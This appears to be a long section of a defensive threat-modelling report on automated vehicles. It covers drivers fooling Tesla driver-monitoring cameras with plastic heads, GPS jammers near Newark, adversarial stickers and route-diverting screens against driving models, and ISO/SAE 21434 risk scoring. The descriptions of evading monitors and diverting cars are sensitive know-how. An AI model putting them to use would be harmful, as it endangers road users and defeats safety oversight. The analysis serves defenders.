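Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator suffers 1,000 nuisance attacks a year at $2,000 each, and also has a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $200 million. Both average $2 million a year. The operator could try a new cleaning contract or a new rule for remote staff and see within months whether nuisance attacks were costing it less. But it would have about a 60% chance of going 50 years without a $200 million attack, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that its defences worked.

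| Motive | What to assume | How to judge a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement or attention | Frequent nuisance | Fewer blocked cars and shorter delays |
| Anger at robotaxis, or a protest about something else | Frequent nuisance, sometimes with passengers in danger | How quickly passengers get away or get help |
| Reckless fun with lasers or radios | Frequent nuisance that could occasionally cause a crash | Whether crews and landing systems cope in tests |
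| Mass casualties | Rare catastrophe | How much harm one stolen login or malicious update could do |

The second row is more complicated when a car has passengers. An operator may be able to absorb the cost of a smashed windscreen, but a rule that works for an empty car can be unacceptable for an occupied one. The operator could keep empty cars away from a riot and accept that vandals will damage a few elsewhere, while treating any attack on an occupied car as an emergency from the start.

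An operator can limit remote access in much the same way against an attacker who wants mass casualties as against a hostile state, so it does not have to decide which is more likely. It can program the car itself to reject any remote command to drive towards people, and it should not let any single employee send new driving software to the whole fleet.

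## Assessing users who trick a system for their own convenience

Some people defeat a safety function without wishing to harm anyone. A driver may fool an attention monitor so he can look at his phone, and an employee may jam GPS to keep an employer from tracking a company van. Neither would call this an attack, but drivers who fool their own cars have probably carried out more evasion attacks on learned models than all the criminals, rivals and vandals in the earlier sections combined.

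### Devices that defeat driver monitoring

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are level 2 systems, so the driver has to keep watching the road. Carmakers check this mainly with a steering wheel sensor, which measures touch or turning force without machine learning, or a cabin camera, which usually relies on a learned model. Tesla relied on the wheel sensor until 2021, when it began using a cabin camera as well.

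The first devices for sale fooled the wheel sensor. One company marketed its device, the Autopilot Buddy, as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, announced in *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) that it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.

Newer products fool the camera. In June 2026 Wired reported that Chinese online shops were selling Tesla owners tiny plastic heads, some with the faces of celebrities. The heads cost $10 to $40, and the camera's neural network mistakes them for attentive drivers, according to newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (2026). Some sellers offer a small screen that shows a moving, blinking face instead.

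This is an evasion attack, although nobody had to calculate a pattern for it, as the researchers did for their stop signs. The model may even correctly detect a face looking ahead, but the system wrongly treats it as the driver's face.

There is less evidence that the heads work than the number of articles suggests, because most of the articles retell Wired's story. Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* (2026) cites one owner who told Wired he had driven for about 30 minutes without a warning. Carscoops also notes that most other carmakers put their monitors elsewhere in the cabin, so a toy that works in a Tesla might not work in another car.

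The heads appeared after Tesla made its monitoring in China stricter. Newmobility.news reports that some owners responded by covering the camera, and that Tesla then warned it would disable driver assistance if anything blocked the view. Owners who wanted to keep the assistance now had to trick the camera.

### How common is it?

Nobody appears to have published a count of drivers who trick a monitor. The trade in plastic heads is small but growing fast, according to newmobility.news, and some have gone to buyers in the United States, Canada and South Korea.

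Counts of sleeping drivers are easier to find. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes dozens of cases in the United States and Canada. But the number of sleepers could be higher or lower than the number of deceivers, because drivers can fall asleep without using a device to trick the monitoring, or stay awake and fool the camera so they can watch television.

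Owners also post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while FSD drives. In *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, Lambert (2026) calls beating driver monitoring a genre. People who want an audience are probably not typical drivers, so the videos show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

The largest relevant figure is for a different device, a hacked one that switches on FSD in countries where it lacks approval. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) reports that Tesla has acted against more than 100,000 vehicles fitted with such devices. The devices do not deceive a learned model, but the figure shows how many owners will fit unauthorised electronics to get a feature they want. If only 1% of them also bought a plastic head, that would be more than 1,000 cars. By contrast, no case of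 a criminal deceiving a driving model on a public road seems to have become public.

Some drivers may trick the system because they are tired of its warnings. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A more accurate monitor would give these drivers less reason to buy a device to trick it, but it would not deter drivers who want to sleep.

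### Regulators and courts

The 2018 letter stopped one product, but Electrek reports that copies stayed on sale. American regulators have since put more pressure on Tesla itself. InsideEVs' *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* reports that the agency demanded information after a Tesla software update added a setting that let people use Autopilot for long distances without being prompted to put force on the wheel. Drivers using that setting would not have needed a device to trick the monitor, because Tesla had weakened it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers, after NHTSA concluded that the existing ones might not prevent misuse.

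In September 2025, a court in China's Zhejiang province convicted a man named Wang who, after drinking, had switched on his car's driver assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fallen asleep. He had fitted a device that imitated a hand on the wheel, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, so his case did not involve learned vision. The car stopped in the road near his destination, where passers-by found him.

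Wang was sentenced to a month and a half in detention and fined 4,000 yuan (about $580), according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which sets a standard for courts nationwide. The court ruled that drivers who use illegal accessories to evade monitoring remain fully responsible, even if they are not in the driver's seat.

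The device may have added little to Wang's sentence. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a drunk driver named Duan slept for more than 100 kilometres before his car stopped in a motorway lane and caused a crash that injured several people. The report mentions no device, yet Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, plus an order to pay compensation. Other differences between the two cases, such as how much each man had drunk, may also have affected the sentences.

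In June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported another drink-driving case, in which the car stopped after its driver fell asleep and did not respond. A device that imitates an attentive driver could disable this safeguard.

### The jammer at Newark airport

In August 2012, engineers at Newark airport, near New York, were testing a landing aid that sends aircraft corrections to their GPS positions, but interference kept blocking the system's GPS reception. A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) officer traced the interference to a pickup truck whose driver, Gary Bojczak, had installed a jammer to stop his employer from tracking him. Inside GNSS's *FCC Fines Operator of GPS Jammer That Affected Newark Airport GBAS* reports that he handed over the jammer voluntarily and later lost his job.

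The FCC proposed a fine of $31,875. Bojczak said he could not afford it, and in 2016 he agreed to pay $2,360 in instalments, according to Flick, Nyman and Cohen (2016), in *FCC Enforcement Monitor*. The FCC suspended the other $29,515 on condition that he did not break the jamming rules again within three years.

Bojczak had no interest in aircraft and probably did not know that the landing aid existed. Such a mistake can happen because, according to 2012 slides on the website of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), sellers advertised privacy jammers with a range of metres to tens of metres, but the real range could reach hundreds or even thousands of metres. The slides list both criminals and honest people who fear for their privacy among the buyers.

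The harm was limited because the landing aid was not yet in service. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, report interruptions to the system from November 2009 but no evidence of direct effects on equipment aboard aircraft.

Other drivers besides Bojczak used jammers near the airport. In 2013 it still detected about five a day on the nearby motorway, mostly on weekdays, although very few had a significant effect. At that rate, roughly 1,300 jammers pass the airport each year. If the FCC fined one of those drivers $2,360 each year, the average would be less than $2 per trip. Losing a job is a bigger deterrent, but only for drivers who expect to get caught.

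Another driver, Hans Reimer, jammed GPS near the same airport in a van leased to his employer. He agreed to pay $5,000, according to Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case* (2019). In *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services, still lists personal privacy devices alongside military interference as a primary source of jamming.

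### The pedestrian and the cautious car

A pedestrian can also take advantage of an automated system without any device. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Each can go or yield. Each does better if the other yields, but yielding is better for either of them than colliding.

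The payoffs below are invented. One unit is the cost of a ten-second delay, and the pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −1 | −1,000, −500 |
| Pedestrian yields | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

In each of the two stable outcomes, one player goes and the other yields. A pedestrian should cross if they expect the car to yield and wait if they expect it to go.

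If there is a 1-in-200 chance that a human driver will not stop, crossing carries an average loss of 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 units, while waiting loses 1. The pedestrian waits, and would step out only to avoid a delay of more than 50 seconds. If the chance with a robotaxi is 1 in 100,000, the average loss from crossing is 0.01 units, so it is worth stepping out to avoid any delay longer than a tenth of a second. If the car is certain to yield, it is worth stepping out to save any time at all.

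The pedestrian gains by delaying the passengers. A robotaxi that yields to 20 such people on one trip loses more than three minutes. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball finds that this disadvantage may slow the adoption of autonomous vehicles in cities, but that the cars may also encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. Some residents would consider such neighbourhoods an improvement.

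The Drive points out that pedestrians also have to recognise which cars are automated. If they can't tell, and the figures above apply, crossing becomes worthwhile only when about 80% of cars are automated. But Waymo's roof sensors make its cars easy to recognise, so pedestrians could exploit them much sooner.

Experiments give the prediction only limited support. In the hidden-driver study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, people mostly treated the apparently driverless car like any other, unless it behaved oddly. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) tested 24 people in the Netherlands and found no significant difference between the gaps they would accept in front of an apparently self-driving car and an ordinary one. But these people had little or no experience of automated cars, and in the game, pedestrians change their behaviour only once they are confident that the car will yield.

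Confidence in automated cars does seem to affect how people behave around them. Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) had 30 people cross in front of automated cars in virtual reality. Participants put more trust in cars that drove defensively, and those with more trust looked at the cars less and kept less distance from them. Nobody can get hurt in virtual reality, so the study may exaggerate how boldly people would behave on a street.

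Real robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians either. In late 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymos driving past him while he waited at a marked crossing in San Francisco. A car can avoid hitting people without stopping for everyone at the kerb, so pedestrians can be less sure that it will yield, but somebody who steps out early enough can still force it to stop.

No large field study seems to have measured whether people who see robotaxis every day step out in front of them more often than in front of other cars. Researchers could test this by comparing street video from San Francisco with video from a similar city without robotaxis. For now, Millard-Ball's argument is a plausible prediction, and there is better evidence for deliberate blocking than for everyday queue-jumping.

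### Customers as attackers

A car's owner has lawful access to it, can try a trick on every commute, and learns from the warnings whether it worked. Tesla can block driver assistance for a week after repeated inattention, which slows experimentation. But someone selling a device that tricks the system has to find a working design only once, and can then sell it to owners with no skill.

Selling the trick also makes it easier to scale than the sign attack, because each buyer pays to carry it out on their own car and nobody has to travel from junction to junction. If a seller spends $2,000 developing a plastic head and earns $25 on each one (invented figures), they recover the cost after 80 sales.

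The buyer may become a victim too. Suppose a driver uses driver assistance for 200 hours a year and values being free to look at a phone at $1 an hour. A $30 device allows this but adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a crash that would cost the driver $1 million and other people another $1 million. On average, the driver gains $200 − $30 − $100 = $70 in the first year, while other people lose $100. A driver who wrongly believes that the car needs no supervision ignores the risk of a crash, expects to gain $170, and would buy the device even if the risk to themselves were far higher.

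A threat model that lists only hostile outsiders will omit users who trick a system for their own convenience, just as it would omit owners who retune their engines. But it makes more sense to plan for pedestrians as ordinary traffic than as attackers, because somebody who goes first at a marked crossing is usually using it as the law intends.

Drivers who fool their monitors are easier to study than spies or extortionists, since many do not think they have much to hide. They post videos and review the devices they use, and Electrek reports that the reviews show buyers want to look at their phones, eat or nap. A manufacturer can read these reviews, buy the devices and test them on its own cars.

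## Comparing an attack on the model with easier ways to the same end

A driver who wants to look at a phone has to deceive the attention monitor, because the monitor is the obstacle. Most other attackers, such as those who want a crash, a ransom or a blocked street, can either attack a learned model or use a method that would work just as well on a car without one. They will usually choose the option with the higher expected gain.

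### Bags over stop signs

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, applied this reasoning to the doctored stop sign, perhaps the most common example in the field. Most papers on defending models assumed that the attacker starts with an ordinary image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to obey that limit. They looked for a product or service where the attacker needs the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

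At a road junction, the attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides the sign from the model in any light and from any angle. A subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing one anyway. (This also means that hiding a sign, by whatever method, doesn't guarantee a crash.)

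The argument applies to other proposed attacks too. Deceiving only the model is often a waste of effort if a person checks its answer. Some researchers have suggested that drivers could alter number plates so that traffic cameras misread them, but a person may review the photograph and would still be able to read the plate. Fake mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat both the software and the reviewer. Similarly, a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger sum will not fool a bank teller who looks at the image, whereas an ordinary forgery might fool both the machine and the teller.

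An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the model to make a mistake. Some defences against subtle changes make this easier, because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If the same figure applied to a car's sign reader, the defence would be worth using only if attackers had altered about one sign in 14 or more.

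### What attackers of other models do

Attackers could also use these methods on systems other than cars. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The title refers to the gradients that most white-box attacks use to calculate the most damaging change to an input.

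They also obtained data from a security company that uses a learned detector to find phishing websites, which imitate real companies' sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, most of which simply differed from anything in its training data. Two researchers then examined 100 pages that it had handled poorly and tried to infer how each had evaded it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports 25 cases of a restyled company name and 11 of a stretched logo, tricks that are decades old. The researchers couldn't ask the phishers what they had intended, so some of these pages may have evaded the detector by accident.

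Phishers can experiment far more easily than someone attacking a car at a road junction, so if phishers don't compute gradients, attackers at junctions seem even less likely to. However, simple tricks may be enough for phishers only because phishing detectors are easier to fool than cars. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated their point for attacks on software that detects network intruders.

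Researchers also tend to leave out the attacker's labour. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

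### Scoring attacks by what an attacker would choose

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to estimate which attacks on perception somebody would actually use. They sorted the attacks in 56 research papers into eight categories and named seven measures that should affect the choice:

- the attacker's knowledge of the system
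- effectiveness
- robustness to weather, light and other conditions
- ease of deployment
- stealth
- cost
- the level of testing (on one component, in a simulation or on a whole vehicle)

So far they have scored only deployment, stealth and cost. They score each factor 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is the most attractive to an attacker, and multiply the three scores to get the risk score.

| Attack | Deployment | Stealth | Cost | Risk score |
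|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch with a misleading pattern | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

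Success in the laboratory is a poor guide to an attack's risk. One laser attack, for example, works well but needs about $10,000 of equipment, including an oscilloscope, an amplifier and a motorised mount that tracks the car's camera. The equipment is hard to carry, and everyone on the street can see it.

The scores are judgements that the authors call subjective, not observed rates of attack, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that anyone has put up a printed pedestrian to stop a car. The ranking also compares attacks on perception only with each other. By the same rules, a bag over a stop sign would score 1 for deployment, 1 for cost and 1/3 for stealth, or 0.33 in total. This is half the patch's score, but only because the total doesn't include whether the attack works.

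### Stickers on commercial cars

Most evidence on the effectiveness of these attacks comes from models and simulations rather than road tests. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps. Even a physical test may not involve a real car. For example, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for a printed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model.

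In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which four they had tested. Without access to the cars' software, they designed stickers against two public detection models, hoping the stickers would also hide signs from the cars.

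Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. The team tested each pairing with three published attack methods and two public models, making 30 combinations, and drove past each one three times. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The sticker failed on all three runs in 28 combinations. In the other two, both with the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%, mostly from tests of whether the attacks carried over between research models.

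One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. When the team showed them a sign for a second or more and then hid it for a minute, they still reacted as if it were there. Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker hides the sign with probability *p* each time. The sticker has to work every time, so its chance of success is *p*ⁿ, which is only 35% for *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10. A fake sign that fools the car with probability *p* each time has to work only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 65% for the same *n* even if *p* is just 0.1. Successive video frames are not really independent, but repeated chances clearly still favor the fake sign.

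The university's announcement was more alarming than these results. It said that anyone with a graphics card, a colour printer and some free software could make the stickers, and that memory made faking a stop sign much easier than the team had expected (UC Irvine, 2025). Both statements may be true, but stickers that usually fail are of little use to an attacker even if they are cheap, and an attacker who wants a car to detect a stop sign can put up a real one.

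Multiplying the patch's risk score of 0.67 by this 6.67% success rate would reduce it to 0.04. The bag's score would stay at 0.33, assuming that the bag always hides the sign. This calculation is crude, and it applies only to an attacker who doesn't know the car and has no chance to practise. An attacker who rented the vulnerable car model could find out in an afternoon which sticker works every time.

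The tests also had limits that could make the stickers look more or less effective than they are. The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They recorded whether the dashboard showed the sign, not what the car did next.

### When the rest of the car overrules the model

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested complete driving programs, called agents, in the CARLA driving simulator. An agent combines a learned model with ordinary software, such as a controller that turns the planned path into steering. The researchers chose three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, that other teams had entered in a public competition. They placed patches in the simulated street to try to make the agents stop or steer wrongly.

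The researchers gave the attacker a lot of help. The attacker had the weights of the image model, though not the rest of the agent's software. There was no human driver, so the patch did not have to be subtle. The researchers also turned off realistic lighting on the patch, because simulated daylight bleached its colours.

The patches stopped all three agents, but steering them was much harder. A patch could make the models in TCP and NEAT plan a turn into the wrong lane, but the cars did not take the turn. If the planned path pointed too far from the next GPS point on the route, the agent steered towards that point instead. When the researchers switched off this rule, the attack worked in TCP but still failed in NEAT, probably because of the controller. The GPS rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

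The attack that worked on every agent therefore had the same effect as the traffic cones protesters used in San Francisco, except that the cones required no copy of the model. The attack meant to steer a car into oncoming traffic, which a cone can't do, failed. None of these agents drives real cars, and a commercial system might have better safeguards or different weaknesses. *AD²* (2026) is less reassuring, since interfering with only some of the camera's frames in the same simulator made driving significantly worse.

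An attacker who has already broken into the car has even less need to deceive the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumed such a break-in and compared several attacks on small research cars. Repeatedly adjusting the pixels to mislead the model disturbed the steering but also noticeably slowed the car's computer. Changing the steering command after the model produced it caused a large, steady error with almost no extra computation. A saboteur with this access could therefore ignore the model, unless the aim was to make the accident look like the model's mistake.

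### Leading a car off its route

The experiment in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, February 2026) comes closest to something that a simpler attack could not easily achieve. The aim was to bring the victim's car to a place of the attacker's choosing without a crash. In simulation, the attacker's car drove about 12 metres ahead with a screen on its back, which showed patterns designed to make the victim's car steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera watched the response, and software changed the pattern whenever the victim's car began to return to its own route.

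In CARLA, the researchers diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving agents. The attack was less reliable for longer diversions, succeeding on 10 of 13 routes with three junctions. It also failed in three of 14 combinations of weather and light, twice because heavy rain blurred the pattern and once because a low sun changed its colours.

In the main tests, the attacker had the victim's model or a similar one. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could work out which model a car uses from its make and public information, but manufacturers do not usually publish the weights of their driving models. The researchers also tested the attack on four routes without using the victim's weights. The patterns still worked well, but they came from a closely related model with the same kind of image-processing network, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outsider could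 attack a commercial car.

One of the agents was TCP, which had resisted Wong and colleagues' steering attack. The two teams used different versions of the simulator, and a screen that keeps correcting the car's course may work where a fixed patch fails. Leading a car down the wrong street may also be easier than pushing it out of its lane. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

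The physical test was much more modest. It used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the screen, and the car's only instruction was to go straight. The patterns turned it left and right as intended. This shows that a screen can affect steering outside a simulator, but not that it can steer a robotaxi across a city.

Sun and colleagues suggest that attackers might divert a passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash or a political figure. They measured whether the victim car drove smoothly, but not whether passengers or an operator's remote staff would notice the wrong route. An operator that compares each car's position with its planned route should notice quickly, and passengers often watch the map on their phones. A kidnapper would also need an accomplice or a second automated car to stay in front of the victim car the whole way, in view of its cameras.

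### Why somebody might still attack the model

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and last longer. A state or a rival company would value deniability most, because exposure could harm it far more than the attack helped it. But a printed pattern offers little deniability. Investigators who find a swirling sticker on a sign know that somebody put it there, whereas they may blame the wind for a fallen sign. Light from a projector or a screen leaves nothing behind, though the victim's cameras may have recorded it.

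Repeatability is a better reason to attack a model. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how to judge a model's errors. He thought it mattered whether attackers could find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against several models. An extortionist threatening a whole fleet would care about all three, as would a terrorist or a rival who wanted a regulator to suspend the fleet. The Irvine tests partly support Goodfellow's view. The two successful stickers worked on every run, so they would probably fool other cars of the same model, but they did not fool other models.

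*PHANTOM* (2025) describes an attack on connected cars using anamorphic art, which looks like a solid object from the right angle. It reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and made the information shared between cars up to 89% more out of date, by one measure. An attack on one car could therefore affect others that never passed the picture, if they relied on that car's messages.

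Hiding an attack from witnesses matters mainly when nobody is driving. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine cannot tell a small change from a large one, so subtlety is useful only against people. In a car with a human driver, a subtle change to a stop sign can even defeat the attack, because an attentive driver will still read the sign and brake, whereas a missing sign deceives the driver too. With a robotaxi, subtlety keeps pedestrians and road crews from noticing the sticker and removing it.

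This could make a sticker worthwhile for a long campaign. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten robotaxis an hour pass a sign, and that a bag would stay on it for two hours and a sticker for 30 days. The bag hides the sign from 20 cars. If the sticker has a 6.67% chance of working, it hides the sign from 480 cars on average, although there is a 93% chance that it fools none. An extortionist might prefer the sticker, but somebody who wants a single crash would not, because investigators would probably find the sticker afterwards.

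An attack on a model can also be selective. A bag affects everyone who uses the junction, while a sticker might affect only one company's cars. This would suit a rival who wants a competitor's cars to fail and its own to pass safely, or somebody who hates robotaxis but does not want to hurt other drivers. For either of them, a sticker that fools one model in four may be better than one that fools them all. A kidnapper or an assassin needs to target one particular vehicle, and a sticker can't do that. The screen in *Beyond Crash* can, but the attacker could also just park a car across the road.

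In war, fooling the machine may be enough, which is why armies disguise aircraft from missiles. On a public road, attacking the model is usually worth the extra work only to someone who highly values at least one of these properties.

### Researchers as attackers

The people proven to have deceived driving models are mostly researchers, apart from drivers who fool their own cars' driver-monitoring systems and a YouTube presenter who used a painted wall. The researchers usually state their motives. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) aimed to find out whether commercial cars were vulnerable in realistic conditions, and reports consistently fooling one. Wang and colleagues reported the two stickers that worked to the manufacturer. Wong and colleagues hoped to help developers build safer agents.

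Researchers also gain publications, degrees and attention. Wang did the Irvine work as a doctoral student. Researchers dominate the record because these rewards depend on attacking the model. Putting a bag over a stop sign would not earn a doctorate, but a criminal who finds that a bag works better than a sticker will use the bag.

Researchers can also give themselves access that an outsider would lack. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, examined 14 published attacks and found that they commonly required the model's weights, its outputs, direct control of its input or the ability to place an object on the victim's route. An outsider usually has only the last of these.

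Publishing an attack can reduce the work for the next person. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks they tested because none of the original teams had released its code. They consulted the original authors, which a criminal could hardly do. Their success rates were within three percentage points of the published figures for two attacks and well above the published figure for the third. Sun and colleagues have released their code, which lets other researchers check the result and design defences but also removes some of the work that might have deterred an attacker.

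### A substitution test

A defender can judge whether an attack on a model deserves a prominent place in the threat model by comparing it with other ways to reach the same goal.

1. Name the attacker's goal without mentioning the model.
2. List three other routes to that goal.
3. Compare all four by cost, certainty, scale and risk of capture.

To make this comparison, the defender has to define the attacker's goal precisely. An attacker who wants to cause a crash may only need to knock over a sign. That wouldn't work for an attacker who wants people to blame the crash on the company's software, because the public would blame whoever knocked over the sign.

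Suppose thieves want to unload a driverless truck before anyone arrives. The entries below are rough judgements that an operator should replace with its own.

| Route | Cost | Certainty | Scale | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the truck with a screen on a lead vehicle | High, and probably needs a similar model | Unproven on real roads | One truck at a time | Medium: the truck's cameras record the lead vehicle |
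| Park a car across the road | Very low | High that the truck stops | One truck at a time | High: the operator sees that the truck has stopped |
| Bribe an employee to change the destination | Medium | Depends on the employee | Several trucks, until someone notices | Medium: the employee may report the offer |
| Steal the goods from the warehouse | Low to medium | Depends on the guards | Possibly many loads | Medium to high |

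A bribed employee could give the thieves as much time as the screen would, without any untested technology. The operator should therefore first control who can change a destination. If changing a destination became very difficult, the screen would look more attractive to thieves, provided that somebody had made it work on a real truck.

An attack on the model matters most when it is better than the other routes in a column the attacker cares about and acceptable in the rest. If another route is as good or better in every column, the defender should deal with that route first. Attackers rank the columns differently. For example, a state may hardly notice the cost, and a person in a crisis may ignore the risk of capture.

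Attacking the model is sometimes the attacker's best option. The Tesla drivers who buy plastic heads have no good substitute. Looking up whenever the car demands it defeats the purpose, covering the camera may get the assistance disabled, and a chauffeur costs far more than $30.

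## Rating the risk under the road-vehicle and aviation standards

After comparing an attack with its substitutes, a manufacturer often has to record the result in a formal risk assessment. UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires such an assessment for type approval, the official permission to sell a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity, which it must renew every three years (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025, *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The regulation does not cover Waymo's cars in American cities, because the United States has not adopted it and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

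The regulation lists threats that a manufacturer must consider. One example is using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading, so the list covers at least some deception of sensors. To rate the risks, manufacturers usually use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard whose procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

### From an asset to a risk value

A TARA starts with an asset, which is anything whose loss or corruption would matter, such as the list of road signs that a car's perception software passes to its planning software. The team names the property an attacker could damage, here the list's integrity (whether it is correct), and describes the resulting harm, called the damage scenario. In this case, the car drives past a stop sign and hits somebody.

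The team then rates the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. For safety, light injuries count as moderate, life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive count as major, and deaths count as severe. Because the standard covers only road users, a ransom that a robotaxi company pays does not count as a financial impact. The company can add a category for its own losses.

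The team then writes a threat scenario, a short statement of how somebody could cause the damage, such as by altering a sign so that the model misreads it. A threat scenario may have several attack paths, each a sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the asset. The team rates the attack feasibility of each path and, in the standard's example, gives the threat scenario the highest of these ratings.

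A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The values below follow *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026), with its verbal ratings converted to numbers. A company may use a different matrix.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
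| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the company decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping the function, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that, in their experience, companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher.

### Five factors, none of them motive

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method for rating attack feasibility open, but an annex gives three example methods. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou give the following point values.

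| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

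A total of 0 to 13 makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

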